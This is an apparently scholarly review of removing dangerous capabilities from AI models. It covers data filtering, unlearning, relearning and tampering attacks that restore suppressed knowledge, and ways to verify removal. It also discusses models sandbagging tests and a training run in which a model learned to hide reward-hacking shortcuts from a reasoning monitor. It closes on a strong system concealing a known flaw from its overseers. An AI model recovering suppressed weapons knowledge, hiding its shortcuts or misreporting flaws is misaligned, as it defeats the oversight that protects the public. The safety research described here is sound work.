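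For weapons, the supporting models have to know more dangerous things. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's experiments with filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing their filters, so they had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. One of the six filters they tried used what they call a canary model, trained or prompted with harmful documents. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document is probably harmful. This applies the first line of Bayes' rule, using a model that can produce harmful text to recognise it.

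A capable model can supply a signal that does well in tests but poorly in use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, another of the six, did best on the synthetic documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second stage to a small fine-tuned classifier, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions instead of lowering it. The small classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ from the ones Claude wrote.

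A developer who is willing to lose harmless text can filter with a crude signal. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* only matched words. Even the more selective classifier made many mistakes. Shilov and colleagues report that when it caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Rathi and Radford found that small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing more text and training a larger model on the rest, but the models lost some general ability.

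Recognising that a passage is about medicine is also much easier than practising medicine, so a classifier with 224 million parameters can filter data for a model eight times its size. Rathi and Radford nevertheless worry about filtering at the frontier, because the models that produced their labels were far more capable than the ones they trained, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to label its data. They partly solved this by training a classifier on labels from a much weaker one. The new classifier outperformed the weaker one on single tokens, but not on whole documents.

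This worry seems manageable for known weapons, because last year's models and human experts can already recognise the relevant papers, and developers can reuse a good filter for many models. OpenAI reused an existing filter for the open-weights model it released in 2025, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). It would be harder to filter for an ability that no existing model has and no expert can describe.

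The knowledge remains only in the documents. DETER needs them for its reversed training, and O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release the data they filtered out.

### Information supplied from outside

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when it is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested their models with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

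Circuit breakers helped because they disrupt the model's processing of dangerous text, whatever its source. Models with both protections resisted answering even when the answer was in the text they were given. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, no combination of defences worked.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without the model. That argument is more persuasive when the person needs a single fact than when they are working on a long project. An agent that searches, compares dozens of papers and explains why an experiment failed does much of the work that an untrained person couldn't, and it may need little stored knowledge of the subject.

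Filtering is still useful for agents that can look up the missing knowledge. Even with a perfect filter, the developer would have to stop the model from looking it up, either by training it not to or by monitoring its searches. If these safeguards never failed, they would also protect an unfiltered model, and the filter would be unnecessary. But they can fail, and when they do, a filtered model gives an attacker less. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about it at length in writing, which would give a monitor much more to read.

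The argument also does not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences for such models, but recommends combining it with other defences because of this weakness.

A closed model's ability to use supplied information can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology, so the model would need no dangerous knowledge of its own.

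### Filtering in larger models

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has explained why the company did not rely on filtering training data to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific information had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought a filter strong enough to make the models unhelpful to an attacker would probably remove so much biology and chemistry that they would no longer be useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less reliable as models do more of their own research. Anthropic preferred its constitutional classifiers, which it can update when new attacks appear. Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with few legitimate uses, such as research on how to control untrustworthy AI systems.

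Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence. He asked whether Anthropic had filtered the documents with a simple word list or in several stages, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own project, adding more general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

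Chen and colleagues answered a few of these questions in one set of experiments. They trained pairs of models from scratch, and kept the number of documents equal by drawing the filtered data from a larger pool. At the setting they preferred, a medium-sized model's score on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on tests of science, code or prose. Guessing gives 25 percent, so they describe this as a one-third reduction in the score above chance. But the model knew little about the subject to begin with, and the 2.9-point drop fits Wei's remark about small effects. They didn't test fine-tuning or practical tasks, so their results can't settle the disagreement. Developers generally publish little about their filtering, and Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that they are "incredibly secretive".

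The published experiments seem to show that filtering works better as models improve, although Wu forecast the opposite and Wei's reasons resemble that forecast. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can do from any text. Larger models gain more from details specific to a subject, and a filtered model can't learn those from other documents.

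These experiments measure the gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model of the same size, but the forecast is about what the filtered model can do. The gap and the filtered model's ability can grow together, as Maiwald and colleagues found with protein models. They measured how well the models' predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The gap widened, but the filtered models still improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones without training on any viral proteins.

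A filtered model can be misused if it is good enough to help, even if it lags far behind the unfiltered one. If filtered models keep improving, they may eventually reach that point. Rathi and Radford themselves warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in the prompt. Among the models in these studies whose sizes are public, the largest has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Wei's account draws on a frontier company's own work but includes no data. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the forecast will come true.

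O'Brien's proposal for closed models would avoid part of the trade-off that Wei describes. A developer would pretrain a model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. Nearly all users would get a version that lacks the sensitive knowledge but might still cover biology up to the first year of a doctorate. The other version would train further on the documents that the filter had removed, and only registered users such as biologists could use it. The developer would have to guard this second version because it would have the full capability.

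## What remains after a capability is suppressed

Most developers start with a model that has already learned the capability. Their methods use the capability by subtracting it, criticising its results or reading it from the activations. These methods don't have to leave it in the edited model, because the signal they need can come from a frozen copy of the original. The capability can still remain, as in the image models that Shin and colleagues studied, which kept a concept after losing its name.

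*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes an experiment that distinguishes between using a capability and retaining it. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until their predictions hardly differed. When the researchers later trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. A version of the experiment with arithmetic showed the same pattern.

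So the Korean survived because training started from weights that contained it, even though the method did not use a model's knowledge of Korean. Distilling a suppressed model into random weights has the opposite result, and the student relearns Korean far more slowly than its teacher. If methods that use a capability tend to leave it in place, this is probably because most of them make small changes to existing weights.

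### Preference training and toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for what such small changes do. They used DPO, the training method that favours the better of two answers, to make a version of GPT-2 less toxic. Each layer of this model contains 4,096 units, and each unit has two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. The units together add

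Σ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

to the activations x, where σ turns negative numbers into something close to zero. The key determines when a unit responds, and the value determines what it adds. Lee and colleagues found units whose values point in the direction of toxicity, and some of them make swear words more likely.

Training lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. It hardly changed the toxic units themselves, but it changed the input that reached them. Suppose a toxic unit has the key (1, 0) and the activation is (2, 1), so the unit responds with a strength of 2. If many tiny changes in earlier layers shift the activation by (−3, 0), it becomes (−1, 1) and the response is close to zero, even though the unit still works. When Lee and colleagues made seven toxic units more responsive, the score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original value.

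*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up co-authored by Lee, found this account incomplete. In four models with up to 8 billion parameters, quieting the most toxic units reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of the effect of DPO. The rest came from slight shifts across all the units, nearly half of which went towards toxicity. This corrects the account of where the suppression happens, but it gives no reason to think that DPO deletes the capability, since the units' values again barely changed.

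### Bringing back facts that nobody retaught

A model that relearns a fact quickly may have kept it or may just learn quickly. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this ambiguity by using facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters unlearn all the facts in a set, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Retraining doesn't teach the model those 157, so if it can recall them afterward, unlearning hadn't removed them.

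Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts to see whether the others came back. They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining. One set came from exam questions in unrelated subjects, and retraining on some subjects brought back facts from others. In every case, the unlearned model recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

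The 88 percent is a ratio of raw scores, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scores 60 percent on questions with four options, a model that knows nothing would score 25 percent by guessing, which would count as a 42 percent recovery. An 88 percent recovery would mean a score of 52.8 percent. That is about 79 percent of the original's margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge is still recovered.

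They also checked the test on a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned the birthdays using only the second half. Its accuracy fell to 35 percent, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers that were supposed to forget one class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features that respond mainly to birds. They then showed the same picture to the original and the unlearned model and changed each bird feature in the unlearned one to

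unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value).

The remaining layers processed the result as usual. If the model now recognised the bird, Jang and colleagues concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

For eight of the 12 methods, accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 80 percent at one or more layers on both datasets. Only EU-K, which resets layers, scored 0 percent at every layer on both datasets. Bad-T, which trains the model to imitate an incompetent teacher on the forget set, never exceeded 7.4 percent. CF-K stayed below 1 percent except at one layer, where it reached 27 percent. Retraining without the forgotten class failed badly because it started from a pretrained model that had already learned the relevant features in its general training.

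The test is less conclusive than these figures suggest. If a feature has a value of 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one, the test inserts 20, which neither model would produce. Because the inserted values depend on the original model, a restored answer mainly shows that the later layers can still turn bird features into the answer "bird", not that the earlier layers still detect birds. A method could also pass by wiping the later layers and leaving the detector intact. None of the 12 models had avoided birds throughout its training, so it's unclear how such a model would score.

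Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, found traces of forgotten pictures in image classifiers without inserting anything. They altered the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. For over 7 percent of the pictures in one dataset, the unlearned model recognised the altered versions more reliably than a model retrained without those pictures did. They also prove that the two models will disagree near forgotten pictures when inputs have many dimensions, but the proof assumes that the models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs.

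### Why training hides more than it deletes

Unlearning usually rewards a model for its output, and the easiest way to change an output is often to add something that cancels it. Suppose a model's stored knowledge adds 5 points to the score of a dangerous word. Training could erase that knowledge, or it could make some unused weights subtract 5 points. Both give a score of zero, but in the second case the knowledge remains, so any later training that disturbs those weights brings the word back.

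Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, call these additions spurious suppressors. Their method mostly blocks changes to weights that didn't promote the harmful output, so that training has to work on the weights that did. They tested the block on a 3-billion-parameter model trained to unlearn harmful answers. Right after unlearning, the model refused about 91 percent of harmful requests with or without the block. After retraining on part of the forget set, it refused 89 percent with the block and 81 percent without it, so the block seems mainly to affect how long the change lasts.

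DPO also encourages shallow changes by penalising the model for moving far from the original. Lee and colleagues suspect that this penalty explains why the changes they saw were so small and widely spread. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules but could still interpret text that used them. That ability faded only after far more training, and a penalty for moving away from the original weights could preserve it.

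Suppression and loss of the underlying representation also respond differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. While the model is learning to avoid the missing rules, its steps mostly point the same way, so t steps of size η move a weight by about ηt. Afterwards the steps are mostly noise, which partly cancels, so the distance grows only as η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes suppression take ten times as many steps, and losing the representation a hundred times as many.

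Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. French came back at once if French text returned to the training data early on, but much less easily after a longer period of English. A developer could therefore try to wait until a capability decays, but the drift is random and would presumably damage anything else that the later training doesn't use. The evidence from larger models is also limited, since only some of the tests on two coding models showed a similar delay.

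Shared representations are another obstacle. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured the directions in which a model's activations vary most. These dominant directions carry structure common to many texts. Unlearning mostly changed them, and relearning often reversed over 90 percent of that change. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that relearning reverses is roughly

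1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95 percent of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 percent. The texts used for relearning vary along the dominant directions too, so training on almost any of them helps to repair the damage.

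A model can also work out what it no longer stores. If a developer deletes the fact that 17 × 24 is 408 from a model that can multiply, the model will calculate it again. Deeb and Roger leave out such cases and admit that their test couldn't measure whether a model had lost the ability to write code, since some code examples help with others. This recovery doesn't show that unlearning failed, because a model that had never seen the fact could calculate it too. The only way to prevent it is to remove the model's ability to multiply.

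### Methods that leave less behind

Xiao and colleagues used their finding to build a method that excludes the dominant directions when calculating how far a model still is from the unlearning goal. They combined it with an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which filters common directions out of each change to the weights. The table shows results for the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, using Deeb and Roger's test. The base method disrupts the model's activations on the forget set. MMLU measures general knowledge.

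| Method | Score after unlearning (%) | Score after retraining on other facts (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Base method | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| Base method, goal ignores dominant directions | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| Base method with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| Both additions | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

With both additions, the model regained only 5.7 points and kept nearly all of its general knowledge. On biology questions it regained 3.6 points. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and the new method did little without it. Li, Li and colleagues also report very small rebounds. Retraining raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's biology score from 31.9 to 32.5 percent after their method, from 32.4 to 33.4 percent after CIR, and from 37.6 to 52.4 percent after plain gradient ascent.

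These results count against the view that unlearning can only hide knowledge, but the attacks were modest. Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned on a fifth of the forget set and adjusted only a small number of added weights. Filtered models have resisted fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens, and nobody has shown that models unlearned with these methods can do the same. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method resists relearning better than older methods but not as well as a retrained model does.

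How the model learned the facts also seems to affect how much remains after unlearning. When Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods left a recovery rate under 35 percent after retraining. A model that had never seen the birthdays could reach 31 percent accuracy after the same retraining, so little seems to have remained. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining, which are easier to undo. Tests on facts taught by fine-tuning may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is.

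Distillation comes closest to real removal. On the small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the strongest version matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. On a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, the method lowered the MMLU score by about 5 points and didn't clearly outperform other methods. The researchers attribute this to too little training, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

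### Open weights, hosted models and accidents

Leftover capability matters most when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then fine-tune the model or alter its internal components, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Training the model to refuse or suppressing a circuit only delays someone who wants the capability until they reverse the change.

With a hosted model, users send requests to the developer's computers and never handle the weights. They can still look for prompts that get around the suppression, but the developer can monitor them, block new attacks and close accounts. Deeb and Roger point out that safety does not strictly require complete removal, because making the information hard enough to reach may be sufficient. The developer can also use methods that act only while the model runs. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, these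 methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

These advantages last only while the weights stay private. A thief who copies the weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open model. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model also gives up part of the protection, though it can still check the customers' training data and test the fine-tuned model.

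A suppressed capability can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a model unlearn ten invented authors, then fine-tuned it on harmless questions. Some were about the same authors' birthplaces and occupations. Others were about different authors' full names, and were worded like the questions whose answers the model had unlearned. With one unlearning method, the questions about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, while the similarly worded questions about other authors restored them within a few steps. In a separate test about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about him. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation in which harmless text can strengthen knowledge that unlearning left in the model, even if the text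 contains none of the deleted examples.

The model had learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, so facts taught that way can return after unlearning, despite Deeb and Roger's result with birthdays. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names much less likely to return. Without such precautions, a company that fine-tunes an open model on its customer-service questions could restore something the developer had suppressed. The company would have little reason to check, because nothing in its data would concern the subject.

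## How to verify that a capability is gone

After suppressing a capability, a developer usually checks the result by trying to recover the capability. Failed attempts don't prove that it is gone. How strong the evidence is depends on how many attempts were made, how varied they were, and whether anyone would have noticed a success.

### What a run of failures shows

Suppose red-teamers make 3,000 independent attempts of one kind, such as asking for a nerve agent recipe as part of a story, and none succeeds. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − p)^3000. That chance drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 0.1 percent, so the red-teamers can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1 percent. For n attempts without a success, the upper limit on p at that confidence is roughly 3/n.

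A success rate below 0.1 percent may still be too high. If one attempt in 10,000 works, red-teamers have a 74 percent chance of seeing no success in 3,000 attempts, but users who make 100,000 attempts will succeed about ten times. Lowering the 0.1 percent limit to one in a million would take about 3 million attempts.

The attempts also have to be independent. Red-teamers could reach 3,000 attempts by repeating 100 prompts 30 times each, but a prompt that fails once will probably fail again. If the repeats add nothing, they have effectively made only 100 attempts, and up to 3 percent of such prompts might work.

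The limit applies only to the kind of attempt the red-teamers made. Three thousand failed stories in English don't show whether requests in Zulu, or requests split into innocent pieces, would also fail. Testers can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of just 20 tokens. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce.

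### Four ways to look

| Test | What it shows if it finds nothing | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | The model does not answer these questions in this form | Questions and an answer key |
| Skilled elicitation | These methods fail at this level of effort | Skill in getting round safeguards, and a way to recognise success |
| Relearning test | The model relearns no faster than one that never had the capability | Permission to fine-tune, text on the subject, a scoring test and a comparison model |
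| Inspecting activations | The information is not there in the form the examiner looked for | Access to activations, labelled examples and a guess about the form |

Asking a model questions is easy, but if it doesn't answer correctly, testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. Skilled elicitation adds worked examples, jailbreaks, tools and many repeated tries, so a failure to elicit the capability is stronger evidence that it is gone. A model may also recognise a test or deliberately underperform on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this problem in its assessment of weapons risks.

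The relearning test matches the definition of removal most closely, if the examiner can compare the treated model with one that never had the capability. But a badly damaged model could also pass, because it learns everything slowly. To rule this out, the examiner can teach both models a harmless new subject and check that they learn it equally fast.

Inspection can find knowledge that a model never expresses, but it can also miss knowledge. Linear probes found almost no dangerous knowledge in the first models treated with RMU. But when Che and colleagues later applied RMU to a different model, fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed. The earlier probe results were evidently not proof that RMU removes knowledge in general.

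*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current benchmarks measure suppression well but can't certify removal. Most published tests also assume an attacker who can only send prompts.

### Changing the model in order to test it

Che and colleagues compared attacks that use prompts with attacks that alter the model itself. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. They tried 11 attacks on each model. Five searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back, and six changed the activations or weights, for example by deleting some weights or fine-tuning the model on biology papers.

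The table shows results for the original model and the best version from four of the methods. The first three columns give scores on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. The last column shows the quality of each model's ordinary conversation before any attack.

| Model | Before attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best attack on the model itself (%) | Conversation (out of 10) |
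|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Circuit breakers left most of the knowledge easy to recover by fine-tuning, although prompts alone recovered almost none of it. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight removal methods a single step raised the score by over 25 points. TAR, which trains a model to withstand fine-tuning, resisted the attacks best, but its models could barely hold a conversation.

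Che and colleagues measured recovery without the ideal comparison, which would be to run the same attacks on a model that had never learned the biology. But sixteen training steps are very unlikely to teach a model that much from nothing. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps.

The results also matter for hosted models, whose users can only send prompts. Che and colleagues propose testing models with attacks stronger than those users can make, to leave a margin of safety. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 when compared with another prompt attack, from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

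If fine-tuning can't bring out a capability, prompts probably can't either, but the five exceptions mean this isn't guaranteed. The developer of a hosted model learns much less from a successful fine-tuning attack, because fine-tuning can greatly overstate what users could get with prompts. Fine-tuning raised the circuit breaker model to 66 percent, while the best prompt reached only 28 percent.

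Developers have not always run such tests, even when they planned to publish the weights. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release mention no attacks of this kind. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks, defences and scoring methods in one toolkit. It measures both harmfulness and general ability after an attack, because an attack can remove a model's refusals but leave it too damaged to be useful.

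### Proxy questions about weapons

Outside researchers often can't see developers' tests for dangerous abilities, and publishing real questions about building weapons would help people who want to build them. *The WMDP Benchmark* instead uses questions that are related to the dangerous knowledge but less dangerous themselves. Academics and consultants first worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. An early version has 4,157 questions, each with four options. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information.

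Some WMDP questions cover precursors. For example, research on making existing pathogens spread more easily comes before the design of new ones, so a model without knowledge of that research probably can't help much with the design. Other questions cover neighbouring knowledge, such as chemistry close to the most sensitive procedures. The rest cover components. A cyberweapon needs a way to spread, a trigger and a harmful payload, and WMDP has separate questions about such parts.

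According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The inference from a low score is sound for models with ordinary training, which tend to learn the dangerous material from sources similar to those for the proxy subjects in the benchmark's questions. It is weaker for a model that has unlearned the proxy subjects, because unlearning could lower the score without removing some of the more dangerous material.

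The proxies also miss whole parts of the task. For instance, the team deliberately left out further material on how to release a pathogen. A multiple-choice question can't show whether a model could work out why an experiment failed. The options can also give hints, as the longest-answer trick showed. WMDP lets anybody compare unlearning methods on the same questions, but a low score doesn't prove that a model is useless to an attacker.

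### How much a pass covers

The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) sets out standards for any claim of removal. The evidence should show that the target no longer influences the model, that closely related knowledge has survived and that the model is still useful. It should also show that recovery attempts fail, that later updates don't bring the target back, and that the tests covered every place where it might remain. The survey says developers should set the pass marks before they start.

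Under these standards, a pass covers only the routes, attack conditions and times tested. An untested route leaves the claim unsupported, and a developer can't make the claim valid by excluding a component that failed. Suppose a product has ten routes through which the knowledge might return. The developer tests eight, and the product passes on seven. If the routes are weighted equally, Xu and colleagues would report that tests cover 80 percent of them and passes cover 70 percent. Neither number is the probability that the product is safe, because the untested routes might be the easiest ways to recover the knowledge and the list of routes might be incomplete.

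One example is a medical assistant that stores information both in its weights and in a searchable memory. After an unlearning procedure, searches of the memory returned none of the deleted items, but the assistant still answered 73 percent of the questions about them correctly. A developer who tested only the memory would have reported success. The assistant may have worked out some of those answers from general medical knowledge, which the memory test also couldn't detect.

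Attacks can also produce false alarms. An attacker who directly optimises the numbers fed into a model may be able to force out a sentence that the model never learned. Xu and colleagues therefore call for negative controls, tests that try to extract material the model can't know. If the attack "recovers" that too, its other successes are weak evidence that the model still has the capability. Che and colleagues took a similar precaution by requiring each attack to work across many questions, so that it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

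Xu and colleagues want any model changed by an attack to be compared with a reference model that has undergone the same change. Such attacks include relearning and quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory and can accidentally bring back suppressed knowledge. Most of the published studies they compared measured forgetting and general usefulness. Far fewer checked whether the target stayed gone after later changes, or listed all the places where it could survive.

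### What the examiner has to know

All these tests need a person or system that can recognise success. Suppose a grader knows little chemistry and notices only one in ten of the answers that would work. If the grader finds no successes in 3,000 attempts, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. A grader who could never recognise a working answer would learn nothing from any number of attempts.

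Failing to find a capability is good evidence that it is gone only if the test would probably have found it had it been there. Such a test needs an attacker who knows what to try and a grader who can tell when an attack has worked. For weapons, both need much of the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. The obvious way to check the test is to run it on a model that still has the capability, as Che and colleagues did with the original Llama model. A developer who wants to prove removal therefore has a reason to keep a dangerous model, in addition to the helpful-only models already used to carry out such tests.

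Saved answers from the original model could replace it for some purposes, such as giving a grader practice after the model is gone. But they wouldn't show whether a new elicitation method works, because testing the method requires a model that still has the capability.

In some fields, a tester can easily recognise success without expertise. For example, they can hide a file on a practice computer and ask a model to break in and report the file's contents. A simple program can check the answer, even if nobody understands how the model got in. There is no safe equivalent for a pathogen, because the only comparable proof would be making the pathogen.

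While developing a removal method, researchers can test it on a harmless subject, for which anybody can write and mark the questions. They have used medicine and invented birthdays, for example. They then have to assume that the method works as well on the dangerous subject. That assumption can be wrong. In one case, facts that a model learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts it learned in pretraining. The harmless subject should therefore resemble the dangerous one in how the model learned it and in how closely it is tied to useful knowledge.

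Experts can write a test on the dangerous subject itself once and keep it sealed. A program gives the model the questions and compares its answers with the key, so the people who run the test don't have to understand it. Keeping it sealed also stops developers from training on the questions. But a program with a fixed key can't grade a long plan or an approach the experts didn't foresee, and outsiders can't check whether the questions are good.

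Trusted examiners can judge such answers. Che and colleagues did something similar on a small scale in their experiments. Only the team members from the UK AI Security Institute knew how their attack worked, but the others could still use the results. *The WMDP Benchmark* suggests giving approved users, such as red-teamers and virologists, access to the unrestricted model while everyone else gets the unlearned one. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

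With these arrangements, a developer can verify removal without a model that has the capability, provided that experts are available and willing to do the work. The examiner still depends on knowledge of the capability, but this is the weakest form of that dependence because people and sealed documents can supply the knowledge. A panel with no expertise could run the same tests and find nothing, but it would learn very little from that result.

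### Training against a detector

If developers train a model against a detector, even a good one, the detector's count alone can't show whether the model has stopped the behavior or learned to hide it. Suppose a model takes 100 forbidden shortcuts in its work and a detector flags 90 of them. Developers then train the model to lower that count, and the detector flags 30. The model may now take about 33 shortcuts, with the detector as accurate as before, or it may still take 100 and hide them better. Training rewards both outcomes equally because the detector's count is the same.

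Google reported in October 2026 on a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Terms associated with reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to earn reward, became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

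If the 26 percent rise means 26 percent more shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

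The run concerned what a model tends to do, but training can spoil a capability test in the same way. If developers train a model to lower a probe's score, the model may come to represent the knowledge in a direction that the probe doesn't read. Training a new probe on the changed activations can sometimes expose this. Training can also spoil relearning tests, because methods such as TAR train directly against fine-tuning attacks. Xu and colleagues warn against treating resistance to an attack used in training as evidence of wider protection.

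Developers can keep one detector out of training and save it for the final check, but a pass becomes less reliable if they use that detector to choose between versions of the model. Suppose they make 20 versions, all of which still have the capability, and the detector misses it 5 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one version passes. The developers would then release that version with a test result that wrongly indicates the capability is gone.

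## Overseeing systems much stronger than their overseers

Testing for a capability requires an examiner who would recognise it, and there may be no such examiner when a system's abilities exceed those of every person and every other model. Suppose an AI system writes the control software for a power grid. It produces a million lines of code that no engineer can follow, with a flaw that would shut the grid down on a very hot day. If detecting or suppressing a capability requires someone or something that has it, and only the strong system can understand such code, then the overseers have to use that system to find the flaw.

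The engineers could miss the flaw because they can't recognise it even when they look at it, or because the system has detected it and doesn't report it. A clear explanation would let the engineers recognise the flaw, but it wouldn't make a dishonest system report the flaws it finds. The two failures also make each other worse, because engineers who can't recognise the flaw can't tell when the system falsely assures them that the code is safe.

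Detecting a capability does not always require having it. For example, a route through a network can be hard to find but easy to check. The strong system is also often not the only one with the capability. Another model of similar strength, or a team of specialists with plenty of time, might understand the code. People can also recognise some harms by their results, such as a blackout, but only after the harm has happened.

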